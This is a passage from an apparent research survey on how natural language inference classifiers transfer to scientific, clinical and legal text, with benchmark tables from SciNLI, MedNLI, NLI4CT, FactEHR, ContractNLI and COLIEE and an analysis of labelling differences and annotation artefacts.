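The classifier trained on MultiNLI scores 91.31 on MultiNLI, 78.18 on SciTail, 47.57 on MSciNLI and 45.40 on SciNLI. The MSciNLI and SciNLI scores are about what a classifier would get without using the sentences. If the merger left the class sizes alone, a quarter of the test pairs in those two datasets are entailments. A classifier that always answered "not entailment" would have a macro F1 of 42.9, and one that picked either label with equal probability would get about 46.7.

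Classifiers trained on scientific text also transfer poorly to MultiNLI. The one trained on SciNLI scores 53.63 there and the one trained on MSciNLI scores 58.72, both more than 30 points below the classifier trained on MultiNLI.

Classifiers transfer well between SciNLI and MSciNLI, losing 1 to 3 points. They transfer moderately well between MultiNLI and SciTail, losing 13 points when tested on SciTail and 18 when tested on MultiNLI. Classifiers trained on a dataset from one pair and tested on a dataset from the other lose 33 to 41 points.

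### Unfamiliar text or a different label?

On a test of school science, a classifier trained on 127,320 pairs of scientific sentences scores more than 22 points lower than one trained on MultiNLI, which includes travel guides and telephone calls but no research papers. The absence of research papers therefore does not fully explain the 45.40.

SciNLI and its successors label a pair as entailment when the second sentence *specifies* the first. Specifying usually means adding information, and in ordinary NLI a hypothesis that adds information to its premise is neutral. In one MisMatched pair, the first sentence reports that binge eating disorder in one or both parents was associated with their children's emotional and behavioural development. The second reports that a diagnosis in both parents directly affected infants' affective problems. Shaik and colleagues label this pair entailment. A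 MultiNLI worker would have good reason to call it neutral, since an association with development in general does not establish a direct effect on one kind of problem.

The crowdworkers' habits may also mislead a classifier on scientific text, since added detail and length were clues to the neutral label in SNLI. In SciNLI, the entailment class has the longest second sentences, at 28.9 words on average, and is the only class in which the second sentence is longer than the first. A classifier that has learned to associate detail and length with the neutral label will wrongly label many of these pairs neutral.

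The reasoning label causes a separate problem, because the merger puts every "therefore" pair under "not entailment". In one public-health pair, the first sentence says that certain marker genes in water come mostly from human sewage, and the second says that they can therefore serve as a proxy for the risk from norovirus and other sewage-borne pathogens. Many "therefore" pairs are not entailments by MultiNLI's standard either. For example, a corpus having too few corrected sentences for evaluation doesn't imply that the researchers built a better one. Others are inferences that a competent reader would accept, and if the classifier accepts one, the table counts that as an error. This matters for step checking because a "therefore" sentence is the closest thing in these datasets to a step in an argument.

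The published scores do not break down the MultiNLI classifier's errors, so it is unclear how many came from rejected specifications and how many from accepted conclusions. A direct test would relabel a few hundred SciNLI pairs under MultiNLI's instructions and score the same classifier again, changing the labels but not the text. None of these experiments does this.

### Changing the field and keeping the labels

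Sadat and Caragea ran the opposite experiment. They trained RoBERTa on one field at a time, with the same four labels and 25,464 pairs for each field, and tested it on every other field. For computational linguistics, they cut SciNLI's training set to that size. The figures are macro F1 over four classes, averaged over three runs, so they aren't comparable with the two-class scores above.

| Trained on | Hardware | Networks | Software | Security | NeurIPS | Comp. linguistics |
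|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | **74.93** | 73.11 | 74.24 | 72.98 | 73.97 | 72.40 |
| Networks | 75.04 | **73.31** | 73.29 | 73.44 | 74.61 | 72.72 |
| Software | 73.60 | 71.25 | **74.44** | 73.24 | 75.31 | 73.06 |
| Security | 72.69 | 70.94 | 74.14 | **74.45** | 73.12 | 72.85 |
| NeurIPS | 73.64 | 71.94 | 71.76 | 71.62 | **76.02** | 74.15 |
| Comp. linguistics | 74.29 | 71.81 | 73.44 | 73.38 | 74.95 | **75.30** |

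The bold figures are for training and testing in the same field. Training in a different field lowered the score by at most 2.9 points, and by 1.5 on average over all thirty transfers. In one case, the classifier trained in a different field scored 0.1 points higher. Scores varied by up to 2.5 points between random seeds, so many of the individual differences could be noise.

Vocabulary seems to matter a little. Hardware, networks, software and security papers use very similar words (the cosine similarity of their word frequencies is 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 means identical), and transfer among these four fields lowers scores by 1.1 points on average. NeurIPS and computational-linguistics papers are less similar to those four (0.61 to 0.76), and transfer between either of them and the four lowers scores by 1.9 points.

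MisMatched is a harder test, because psychology and public health are much further from computer science than networks are from hardware. Shaik and colleagues trained classifiers on SciNLI, MSciNLI and the two combined. RoBERTa scored 2.8, 1.6 and 0.7 points lower, respectively, on MisMatched than on the test set matching its training data. SciBERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on scientific papers, scored 0.8 points lower on MisMatched after training on SciNLI, but about a point higher in the other two cases. The test sets being compared may not be equally hard. The researchers also used 300 labelled MisMatched pairs to decide when to stop training, so the new fields had some influence on the classifiers.

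Changing the field under one labelling scheme therefore lowers scores by about 3 points at most, while moving from MultiNLI to the same kind of text lowers them by 35 to 41. The gap between these drops can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the move from MultiNLI also changes the genre. Security papers and psychology abstracts differ in vocabulary, but their sentences are all long, formal and written for specialists, unlike MultiNLI's. SciTail doesn't separate the two effects either, because its sentences are short and share about as many words as SNLI's pairs do. The difference in labels probably accounts for most of the larger drop, though no published figure shows how much.

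### Surface patterns as a rival explanation

Lappin interprets much of the same evidence differently. He takes the results of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis as a sign that BERT cannot extend what it learned to new kinds of inference. He also cites a 2021 study by Talman and others in which BERT scored unreasonably well on meaningful pairs after being fine-tuned on meaningless corrupted sentences. In his view, these models match surface patterns and do little reasoning about meaning.

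The corrupted-sentence result is good evidence that the classifiers use surface patterns, but this alone doesn't predict which transfers will fail. The classifiers lose 2 points between fields, which Lappin himself reports and calls slight, but 40 points between MultiNLI and SciNLI. Surface patterns can explain both losses if the patterns come from the way a dataset was made. SciNLI, MSciNLI and MisMatched were made the same way, so they will share any patterns that method produces.

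RoBERTa can often predict the label of an MSciNLI pair from the second sentence alone. Sadat and Caragea found that it scored 52.55 when given only that sentence, against 77.21 with both. Chance on the four balanced classes is 25. The second sentence can still reveal the label after the word "However" is deleted. For example, one contrasting pair continues "it has been challenging to come up with" a simple neural mechanism, and a reader could guess the label from that alone.

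Shaik and colleagues ran the same check on MisMatched, using a classifier trained on computer-science pairs. It scored 54.64 from the second sentence alone, so the clues it had learned from computer science also appear in psychology and public health. They concluded that their dataset is free of such clues because this score is far below the 78.11 for both sentences. That conclusion is too generous, since 54.64 is more than twice what guessing would give. Some of the classifier's stability across fields therefore comes from clues that the fields share.

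On MSciNLI, a classifier that doesn't see the premise still achieves about 55% of the accuracy gain over guessing that a classifier given both sentences achieves. The share is roughly 63% for SNLI and 44% for MultiNLI, based on figures from Gururangan and colleagues. This comparison is rough because the classifiers differ, but the scientific pairs seem less affected by these clues than SNLI and no less affected than MultiNLI, even though nobody wrote their sentences for the dataset.

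### What mixing fields adds

Sadat and Caragea found, roughly, that mixing several fields in the training data doesn't help much unless it also makes the training set larger, as we would expect if the field hardly matters. They compared RoBERTa trained on 25,464 pairs from the test field with RoBERTa trained on about as many pairs drawn equally from all five MSciNLI fields. They also trained it on all 127,320 pairs.

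| Training data | Hardware | Networks | Software | Security | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test field only | 74.93 | 73.31 | 74.44 | 74.45 | 76.02 |
| Five fields, same total size | 75.06 | 73.20 | 74.49 | 73.73 | 75.75 |
| Five fields, five times the size | 77.79 | 75.45 | 77.10 | 77.71 | 78.04 |

The scores in the first two rows are statistically indistinguishable, though only a fifth of the pairs in the mixed set came from the test field. The extra data added 2 to 4 points. A larger training set from another field can also work better than a smaller one from the test field. A classifier trained on SciNLI's full training set, which is all computational linguistics, scored 78.36 on NeurIPS pairs, while one trained on the smaller NeurIPS set scored 76.02.

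Combining SciNLI and MSciNLI gave the best results of all:

| Trained on | Tested on SciNLI | Tested on MSciNLI |
|---|---|---|
| SciNLI | 78.08 | 75.19 |
| MSciNLI | 76.74 | 77.21 |
| MSciNLI plus a small sample of SciNLI | 77.78 | 77.37 |
| Both in full | 79.48 | 78.07 |

Classifiers trained on MSciNLI lose 1.3 points on SciNLI, while those trained on SciNLI lose 2.0 points on MSciNLI. Sadat and Caragea attribute the smaller loss to MSciNLI's diversity, but MSciNLI is also a quarter larger, and the difference is less than a point. The evidence for diversity is a little stronger on MisMatched, where BERT, RoBERTa and SciBERT all scored highest after training on the combined set, though that set was also the largest.

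Unlabelled text from the new fields also helped. Shaik and colleagues collected about 120,000 sentence pairs from psychology, engineering and public-health papers in which no linking phrase marked the relation. They labelled the pairs with a trained SciBERT, discarded those with low-confidence labels, and trained a new SciBERT on the rest, then on the usual training pairs. This raised the score on MisMatched from 78.17 to 79.66.

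### Where the remaining errors are

Even the best of these fine-tuned classifiers scores a little below 80 with four labels. On MisMatched, SciBERT did worst on reasoning pairs. It labeled 428 of the 600 correctly and mislabeled 79 as entailment, 60 as contrasting and 33 as neutral.

For checking an argument, the distinction between entailment and reasoning may not matter, so a developer could accept a step if SciBERT gives it either label. Adding up the published error counts shows that this rule would accept 85% of the pairs in those two classes and reject 87% of the others. The 87% doesn't measure how well the classifier catches faulty steps, because the other pairs are contrasts and unrelated sentences, and none is a bad conclusion drawn from a relevant reason. Researchers write "therefore" in published papers when they believe the conclusion follows. The annotators judged how the sentences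 were related, not whether the inference was sound, and a language model's faulty step would usually look like a reasoning pair too.

Some errors come from missing knowledge. In one SciNLI pair, the first sentence says that studies found the language model BERT to be considerably overparametrised. The second says that one can remove parts of it without hurting its performance. The label is entailment, but SciBERT predicted contrasting. Seeing the connection requires knowing that an overparametrised model has more parameters than it needs.

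Sadat and Caragea measured how much domain knowledge helps people with this task. They had three annotators with a background in the relevant fields and three without relabel a small random sample of the MSciNLI test set. The experts scored 89.33 macro F1 and the non-experts 79.78. RoBERTa's 77.21 is about 12 points below the experts but only 2.6 below the non-experts, whose individual scores had a standard deviation of 4.4. The classifier is about as good as a trained layperson at this task. The experts' lead may be somewhat inflated, since the test set contains only pairs on which a majority of similarly knowledgeable annotators had agreed with the linking phrase.

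### Prompted and fine-tuned language models

The 2024 paper also tested general-purpose language models by describing the four relations in a prompt. The best, Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters, scored 51.77 on MSciNLI when given one example of each label. In the 2025 tests on MisMatched, GPT-4o scored 62.73 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 62.95 under similar conditions. All three models are several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

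Shaik and colleagues conclude that small fine-tuned models outperform large prompted ones, but results in their appendix suggest that fine-tuning matters more than size. Llama-2 scored 46.24 on MisMatched when prompted with four SciNLI examples and 82.87 after fine-tuning on SciNLI's training set. The fine-tuned score was about 3 points above the best small model's and about a point below Llama-2's 83.83 on SciNLI.

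The fine-tuning pairs were all about computational linguistics, so they can't have taught Llama-2 much about psychology or public health. But they gave it a hundred thousand examples of how SciNLI's makers use the word "entailment", which the one-line definitions in the prompt evidently hadn't made clear. Part of the 37-point gain may reflect how badly an early chat model followed a multiple-choice prompt. Still, the gain came on text from fields the training pairs never covered, which is hard to explain if unfamiliar subject matter had kept the score down.

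## How well do they work on clinical text?

The scientific datasets changed both the subject and the meaning of "entailment", so we can't tell from them how much each change lowers performance. MedNLI comes closer to separating the two. Romanov and Shivade kept SNLI's three labels and nearly all of its instructions, but took the premises from hospital notes and had doctors write the hypotheses. The main differences from SNLI are the vocabulary and the knowledge a reader needs.

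### How doctors wrote MedNLI

The premises come from MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Romanov and Shivade used only the "Past Medical History" section of each note, which their clinicians considered the richest source of inferences. A clinician read one sentence from that section and wrote a true, a possible and a false statement about the patient, as SNLI's workers had done for captions. In the instructions, the example sentence "Patient has type II diabetes" had "Patient suffers from a chronic condition" as its true statement and "Patient has hypertension" as its possible one.

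In the pilot with two radiologists, Cohen's kappa was 0.78 on 552 pairs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With three equally common labels, that is roughly 85% raw agreement. Two medical residents then joined them, and in six weeks the four clinicians wrote 14,049 pairs from 4,683 premises. There was no time or money for a second doctor to check the labels, so each pair has the label its writer intended. If a second doctor would dispute about one label in seven, a classifier that scores well above 85% may be predicting what the writer intended rather than what the premise medically implies.

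### What direct transfer cost

Romanov and Shivade trained three neural networks on MedNLI's 11,232 training pairs. The simplest adds up the vectors that represent the words of each sentence. InferSent and ESIM read the words in order, and ESIM also compares the two sentences word by word. They then trained the same networks on SNLI, and on five MultiNLI genres one at a time, and tested them on MedNLI with no further training. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over six runs (the transfer rows are subtractions from the published losses):

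| Trained on | Word-sum model | InferSent | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | 70.2 | 73.5 | 73.1 |
| SNLI | 48.4 | 49.3 | 50.3 |
| MultiNLI, fiction | 48.6 | 47.9 | 51.7 |
| MultiNLI, *Slate* magazine | 47.0 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| MultiNLI, government | 46.4 | 46.3 | 46.9 |
| MultiNLI, travel | 44.8 | 44.4 | 49.6 |
| MultiNLI, telephone | 44.5 | 46.2 | 47.5 |

Networks trained on SNLI instead of MedNLI were 21.8 to 24.2 points less accurate, scoring about 50% where guessing would give 33%. None of them did better than a much simpler system trained on MedNLI, which scored 51.9% using 35 hand-designed features such as word overlap and negation.

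ESIM lost 22.8 points on MedNLI, a large but not unusual drop. It lost 26 points on SNLI when trained on MultiNLI, and neither of those corpora is medical. MedNLI is harder, so ESIM had less accuracy to lose there. It kept about 43% of its advantage over chance on MedNLI and 51% on SNLI. Moving to clinical notes therefore seems to hurt performance only somewhat more than moving between two everyday corpora.

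A classifier trained on MedNLI's hypotheses alone, without the premises, scored 61.9. Romanov and Shivade call this an F1, but it is probably an accuracy, like the SNLI and MultiNLI figures they quote beside it. It is at least 10 points above the score of every transferred network, although those networks were given both sentences. By this measure, clues in the doctors' sentences account for roughly 70% of InferSent's gain over guessing on MedNLI, compared with 63% on SNLI. Even InferSent's 73.5% is therefore weak evidence that the network compares a patient's history with a claim about it.

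Training on a general corpus before fine-tuning on MedNLI's 11,000 clinical pairs helped little. The largest gain was 2.4 points, for the word-sum model. InferSent gained at most 0.9 points and ESIM at most 0.3, and starting from SNLI, which has hundreds of thousands of pairs based on photo captions, usually made both worse.

Clinical word vectors helped more. InferSent reached 76.6% with vectors trained on Wikipedia and then on MIMIC-III's notes. Vectors from medical abstracts added only 0.6 points, even though the abstracts contained almost three times as many words as the notes, so the way clinicians write seems to matter as well as the subject. But the notes had an advantage because MedNLI's premises come from the same database. Vectors trained on one hospital's notes might help less with another's.

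### Which inferences went wrong

Most errors confused entailment with neutral. These are typical mistakes by networks that had trained on MedNLI:

| Difficulty | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | "WBC 12, Hct 41." | "WBC slightly elevated" | entailment | contradiction |
| Abbreviations | "No CP or fevers." | "Patient has no angina" | entailment | neutral |
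| Medical knowledge | An EKG showed T-wave depression | "Patient has a normal EKG" | contradiction | neutral |
| Negation | "Head CT was negative for bleed." | "The patient has intracranial hemorrhage" | contradiction | neutral |
| World knowledge | "The infant emerged with spontaneous cry." | "The infant was still born." | contradiction | entailment |

Comparing the sentences in the first row requires knowing that a white-cell count of 12 is slightly above the usual range. The second row requires connecting chest pain ("CP") to angina.

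These errors count equally in three-label accuracy, but they would have different effects in a step verifier that accepts only entailments. It would wrongly reject the first two hypotheses. It would also reject the next two, correctly, despite the wrong label. It would wrongly accept the stillbirth hypothesis and one that names a proton pump inhibitor when the patient received a different treatment, a "GI cocktail" (a mixture for stomach pain).

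Larger models now handle much of the clinical shorthand. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) tested language models on MedLingo, a set of questions about clinical jargon. LLaMA 7B scored 54%, Llama 3.3 70B scored 83% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96%. Medical training also helped when model size was the same. Clinical Camel 70B scored 80%, compared with 73% for the general LLaMA 2 70B.

### What newer models score on MedNLI

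The networks above all predate pre-trained transformers such as BERT. Some general-purpose language models of 2024 did better on MedNLI without medical fine-tuning. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (*FactEHR*, 2024) asked five of them, yes or no, whether each premise in the test set entails its hypothesis. GPT-4o was right on 90.6% of the pairs, Llama 3 70B on 89.0% and Llama 3 8B on 80.2%.

A yes-or-no question is easier than a choice among three labels, since a model that always answered "no" would score about 67%. GPT-4o made about 72% fewer errors than such a model, and Llama 3 8B made about 40% fewer. On the three-label task, InferSent had made about 60% fewer errors than a model that always gave the same label.

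Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested 56 language models on MedNLI and five other medical datasets in 12 languages. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 77.25%. *HealMed* (2026) reports results for 14 models on samples of the same six datasets in nine languages. The models' mean accuracy was 15 points lower in Swahili than in English and 29 points lower in Zulu.

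Specialised medical training has a mixed record. The five most accurate models in HealMed, averaged over languages and datasets, were all general commercial ones. These averages combine exam questions with inference tasks, so they don't show how much medical training helps on MedNLI alone.

### Trial reports and long premises

MedNLI's premises are single sentences, while a checker may have to read several pages. *NLI4CT* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) takes its premises from 1,000 reports of breast-cancer trials. Each premise is a section of a report covering eligibility, treatment, results or adverse events. Domain experts wrote 2,400 statements about the reports, and 40% of the statements compare two trials. The experts produced false statements by rewording true ones. The only labels are entailment and contradiction, so the corpus does not test whether a classifier can recognise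 a claim that the report neither supports nor contradicts.

Jullien and colleagues trained several models on 1,700 statements and tested them on 500. They also prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo without training it:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | F1 for entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Always "entailment" | 50.0 | 0.67 |
| BERT, statement only | 60.6 | 0.626 |
| BERT | 55.0 | 0.528 |
| RoBERTa | 64.2 | 0.628 |
| BioBERT | 63.8 | 0.644 |
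| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 62.0 | 0.604 |

The best F1, 0.644, is lower than the score for accepting every statement. Accuracy is more informative here, and the best is 14 points above guessing. Volunteers who relabelled 100 of the test statements got 85% right. If anything, the models' scores are too high, because the researchers chose which version of each model to report by its score on the test set.

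BERT did better without the trial report than with it. BioBERT, which is BERT with extra pre-training on biomedical text, was almost 9 points more accurate than BERT, but RoBERTa matched it without any biomedical pre-training. BioBERT reached an F1 of 0.96 on the statements it was trained on, so it had largely memorised them.

Arithmetic seems to be a bigger problem than length. A typical statement might require adding up every kind of cardiac event in one group of patients and comparing the totals. BioBERT's F1 was 0.588 on statements involving numbers or comparisons, which make up 62% of the test set, and 0.686 on the others. Many of the premises exceed the 512 tokens these encoders can read, but giving the models only the relevant facts made no significant difference.

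Jullien and colleagues attribute the low scores to the shift from general to biomedical text. Their experiment can't show this, because they trained the models on trial reports and never tested one trained on SNLI or MultiNLI. Too few training examples and difficult arithmetic would explain the results equally well.

The corpus became the basis of two competitions, *SemEval-2023 Task 7* (2023) and a successor in 2024. One entry in the second, *Lisbon Computational Linguists at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024), used Mistral 7B, a generative language model, and enlarged the training set. Another, *SEME at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024), compared BERT-style encoders with generative models and noted that the task requires quantitative and common-sense reasoning as well as medical knowledge.

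### Does the kind of inference matter?

A single accuracy figure can conceal inferences that a model almost always gets wrong. Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, wrote 80 items from templates, 20 for each of four kinds of inference. Their system, CARENLI, consists of prompted language models with separate jobs. One identifies the kind of inference, another solves the item using rules for that kind, a third verifies the answer and a fourth makes corrections. The ranges below cover four models, from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro:

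| Kind of inference | What the model must judge | Accuracy with ordinary step-by-step prompting (%) | Reported verifier accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Whether a treatment produced an outcome | 37.0–67.7 | 60.0–98.0 |
| Compositional | Whether drug, dose, schedule and patient fit together | 0.0–26.3 | 15.6–49.1 |
| Epistemic | Which of several conflicting claims to believe | 10.3–32.0 | 64.0–79.7 |
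| Risk | How serious and how likely a harm is | 25.5–31.5 | 46.9–81.2 |

One compositional item describes an elderly leukaemia patient receiving fludarabine at 120 mg/m² a day for 14 days, and the statement predicts remission and longer survival. The drug suits the disease, but the standard dose is 25 mg/m² a day for five days, so the regimen would be toxic. DeepSeek R1 with an ordinary prompt still labelled the statement as entailed. A classifier that matches the drug to the diagnosis would make the same mistake, and nothing in the premise would correct it.

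Jullien and colleagues count the verifier as right when it approves a correct answer or flags a wrong one. In all 32 combinations of model, kind of inference and set-up, its accuracy is identical to the solver's accuracy before correction. A verifier that approved everything would produce the same result, because it would be right exactly when the solver was. The verifier can't have approved everything, since some answers changed afterwards, but correction never raised accuracy. The paper's claim that its verifiers detect errors with "near-ceiling reliability" therefore lacks support. The differences in verifier accuracy between kinds of inference are probably real, but they reflect how hard the problems are for the solver.

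The gain over ordinary prompting also comes partly from how the labels are defined, since models given CARENLI's rules would score higher even if they reasoned no better. The rules can label an unsupported causal claim a contradiction, where a MultiNLI worker would call it neutral. In another item, a patient has back pain, leg weakness and urinary retention, and the statement that an emergency MRI is required counts as entailed. The statement is sound medical advice, but it doesn't follow from the words.

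### Facts that models extract from patient notes

People wrote the hypotheses in MedNLI and NLI4CT, but Munnangi and colleagues used language models to build the FactEHR dataset. Four models broke 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems into short factual statements. The researchers paired each statement with its note to test whether the note supports it, and each sentence of a note with the list of statements to test whether the list left anything out. GPT-4o judged all 987,266 pairs, and seven clinical experts labelled 1,036 of them.

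Munnangi and colleagues had put the same yes-or-no question to GPT-4o on MedNLI and three other existing datasets. The first four rejection rates below follow from its published precision, recall and accuracy:

| Test set | Entailed pairs accepted (%) | Other pairs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.0 | 97 |
| MultiNLI | 82.0 | 97 |
| SciTail | 83.6 | 94 |
| MedNLI | 76.0 | 98 |
| FactEHR, clinicians' labels | 96.1 | 65 |

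GPT-4o is a strict judge on MedNLI, rejecting about a quarter of the inferences doctors consider sound and accepting almost none of the others. On FactEHR, it accepts nearly every sound pair but also more than a third of the others. Its overall accuracy is similar on the two, 90.6% and 86.7%, so accuracy alone doesn't show this difference. Munnangi and colleagues had expected 87%, based on the rejection rate in an earlier set of FactEHR pairs that they used to develop the judge.

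Several things could explain the leniency. The premises are often whole notes, and discharge summaries average about 2,250 tokens. The clinicians also applied a strict rule that every part of a claim must follow from the text. Under this rule, "Left pleural effusion increased from prior scan" does not entail that a CT scan shows the increase, because the sentence doesn't mention CT. Such errors are subtler than the false sentences doctors write on request. The clinicians did not always agree with each other (their kappa was 0.67), and in about half of the pairs a human wrote the hypothesis. The 65% therefore can't be attributed to machine authorship alone.

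GPT-4o may be a reasonable substitute for human judgment, as Munnangi and colleagues conclude, when estimating how good a strong model's output is, but this looks doubtful for weaker models. Clinicians reviewing 20 notes judged 45% of the facts from Llama 3 8B correct, while GPT-4o accepted about 84% of that model's facts on procedure and nursing notes. The comparison is loose because the sets of notes differ and the reviewers' written instructions for "correct" were unclear, but the gap is very wide.

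Using GPT-4o to judge the pairs cost $10,163, or about one cent each, so checking every sentence a hospital system writes would quickly become expensive. Munnangi and colleagues also tried RoBERTa, which is far cheaper to run, and found it consistently worse than the large models, but they published no figures for it.

Other researchers already use smaller clinical classifiers on generated text. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), for example, uses clinical NLI models to check that reworded patient descriptions keep their meaning. But *MedCite* (2025) found weak agreement between one such classifier and doctors when both judged whether cited sources support model-written medical answers. SciFive-MedNLI, a biomedical text model fine-tuned on MedNLI, had correlations of only 0.26 and 0.19 with the doctors' judgments on the two measures used. The general models Llama-3.1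 and Mistral agreed with the doctors best, ahead of GPT-4o. Judging a citation is a different task from reading a patient's history, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of machine authorship. Still, training on doctors' own sentence pairs was not enough to make the classifier judge generated medical text as doctors do.

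## How well do they work on legal text?

In legal entailment, the premise is a contract or an article of law, and the hypothesis is a claim about what someone may do, must do or can no longer do. The premise often contains the deciding fact, but in another clause or under another name, whereas classifiers often failed on MedNLI because the premise left out a medical fact.

### What decides a legal entailment

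An exception can change a clause from contradicting a hypothesis to entailing it. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) discusses a clause that forbids the recipient of confidential information to disclose it to anyone "except its employees or partners". The exception makes the clause entail the hypothesis that the recipient may share information with some employees, which the prohibition alone would contradict. The exception may also appear pages after the rule.

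Defined terms cause a similar problem. A contract may let the recipient's "Representatives" see the information, but whether that includes outside consultants depends on a definition elsewhere in the contract.

Cross-references in statutes are a further difficulty. Article 210 of Japan's Civil Code gives a landowner a right of way over other land, and Article 267 extends that right to a superficiary, who has a right to use someone else's land. Goebel, Kano and colleagues (2024), in *Overview and Discussion of the Competition on Legal Information, Extraction/Entailment (COLIEE) 2023*, report that every search system in the competition found Article 210 for a question about superficiaries, but none found Article 267, which shares few words with the question. A classifier given only Article 210 should answer "neutral", even though the claim is legally correct.

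A small change of wording can also make a legal statement false. Under Article 126, the right to rescind an act lapses five years after it becomes possible to ratify the act. One bar-exam statement repeats nearly all of the article's words but is false because it measures the five years from the act itself.

### Non-disclosure agreements

Koreeda and Manning collected 607 non-disclosure agreements from search engines and from EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database of company filings. They wrote 17 hypotheses, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination of Agreement", and applied all 17 to every contract, giving 10,319 pairs. A contract can entail a hypothesis, contradict it or not mention it. For the first two labels, the dataset also marks the sentences or list items that support the label.

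Paralegals reviewed the hypotheses, but a computational linguist made the final labelling decisions, with help from two Mechanical Turk workers on many of the contracts. The labels reflect a careful non-lawyer's reading, unlike MedNLI's, which reflect what doctors would infer.

The contracts average 2,254 tokens, and 86% exceed the 512 that BERT can process at once. Koreeda and Manning's classifier therefore processes each contract in overlapping windows and estimates how likely each sentence is to be evidence. It averages the label probabilities from all the windows, giving more weight to those that seem to contain evidence. Versions with a plain average were about 46% accurate during tuning, compared with 78 to 80% for versions with the weighting. A step verifier that cuts a long premise into pieces would also have to decide how much weight to give each piece.

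These are the 2021 results on the test contracts, averaged over the 17 hypotheses:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | F1 for contradiction | F1 for entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label for each hypothesis | 67.4 | 0.083 | 0.428 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 73.3 | 0.197 | 0.641 |
| BERT-large | 87.5 | 0.357 | 0.834 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 88.5 | 0.360 | 0.855 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, first trained to find clauses in contracts | 89.2 | 0.405 | 0.859 |

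Overall accuracy is near 90%, but the classifiers are weaker on contradictions, which are too rare in the dataset to affect that figure much. Contract reviewers most need to find contradictions because these show where an agreement departs from the terms the client wants.

A high score on ContractNLI is weak evidence that a classifier could judge the steps in a chain of reasoning, because each step is a new hypothesis. ContractNLI uses the same 17 hypotheses in training and testing, so a model can learn what to look for with each one without relying on its wording. When Koreeda and Manning replaced each hypothesis with an arbitrary symbol, BERT-large's accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 84.9%.

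Exceptions did much more damage. For each hypothesis, Koreeda and Manning compared contracts that have its more common label with contracts that have its rarer one, leaving out those that don't mention the matter:

| Contracts | Accuracy on the common label (%) | Accuracy on the rare label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No exception within the clause | 91 | 77 |
| Exception within the clause | 92 | 40 |
| No exception elsewhere in the contract | 98 | 72 |
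| Exception elsewhere in the contract | 90 | 0 |

The zero is probably based on fewer than five cases, since the comparison used only the 61 development contracts. The drop from 77% to 40% is based on somewhat more data, and it suggests that the classifier often gives the usual answer when an exception changes the result.

Koreeda and Manning also concluded that references to defined terms cause no extra difficulty. But every contract with such a reference had the more common label for its hypothesis, so a classifier could label them correctly without reading the definition.

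Giving BERT-large the correct evidence sentences raised its F1 for contradiction from 0.49 to 0.62 on a two-label version of the task. Part of the difficulty is therefore finding the right clause, and much of the rest is interpreting it.

*LegalBench* (2023), a set of legal tests for language models, includes an easier version of the task that supplies a short excerpt and asks only whether it supports the hypothesis. Some of the unsupportive excerpts contradict the hypothesis, but others are random excerpts paired with other hypotheses, and a model can reject many of those by noticing that the subject is different.

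### Japanese bar-exam questions

One task in COLIEE, an annual competition, uses statements from the Japanese bar examination. The organisers supply the relevant articles of the Civil Code, in Japanese and in English translation, and systems judge whether each statement is true or false. The 2023 edition had 996 training questions and 101 test questions from the 2022 examination. In principle the articles entail either the statement or its negation, so the task does not test whether a system can catch conclusions that the premise leaves open, as a step verifier must.

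Brackin (2026), in *Privacy Washing*, cites a COLIEE 2023 score as evidence that NLI models lose accuracy on legal text. A DeBERTa-large model fine-tuned on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 66.34%, while such models exceed 90% on general benchmarks. Goebel and colleagues confirm the score in the official results, listing 67 right answers out of 101. But the team had also fine-tuned the model on COLIEE's own training questions, relabelling "yes" as entailment and "no" as contradiction. Without a score from before that extra training, we can't tell how much accuracy a model trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI would lose on legal text.

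The comparison with 90% is also misleading because guessing scores about 33% on three labels and about 50% on two. These are the results for the same 101 questions:

| System | Correct answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 52 | 51.5 |
| DeBERTa-large, trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and COLIEE | 67 | 66.3 |
| Best system combining BERT-style models with rules | 70 | 69.3 |
| Winner, a prompted language model | 79 | 78.2 |
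| Best run outside the official ranking | 82 | 81.2 |

The DeBERTa model made about 31% fewer errors than a system that always answers "no". It accepted 38 of the 49 true statements (78%) but rejected only 29 of the 52 false ones (56%). That is a poor result for a checker, since more than two in five false statements would pass. The balanced F1, which is the harmonic mean of those two rates, is about 0.65, and the macro F1 is about 0.66. With so few questions, the margin of error on the accuracy is about 9 percentage points either way.

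The team attributed 14 of the system's 34 mistakes to errors in matching people in the question with roles in the article. In a typical question, A has deposited a painting with B and sells it to C, while the article refers to a principal, an agent and a third party. Seven mistakes concerned conditions and six concerned negations. Only two concerned exceptions, which had caused a lot of trouble in the contracts.

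Smaller models did poorly even with legal pre-training. The same team fine-tuned four versions of Legal-BERT, a BERT trained on European and American legal documents, and they scored 50 to 58%, hardly better than always answering "no". A DeBERTa with only 22 million parameters, trained on SNLI and another general NLI set, reached 65%. These models differ in design as well as training, but the comparison gives some reason to think that training on crowdsourced pairs helps models with statutes. The survey *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models for artificial intelligence* (2023) describes an earlier COLIEE entry that added SNLI to the training data of a RoBERTa model.

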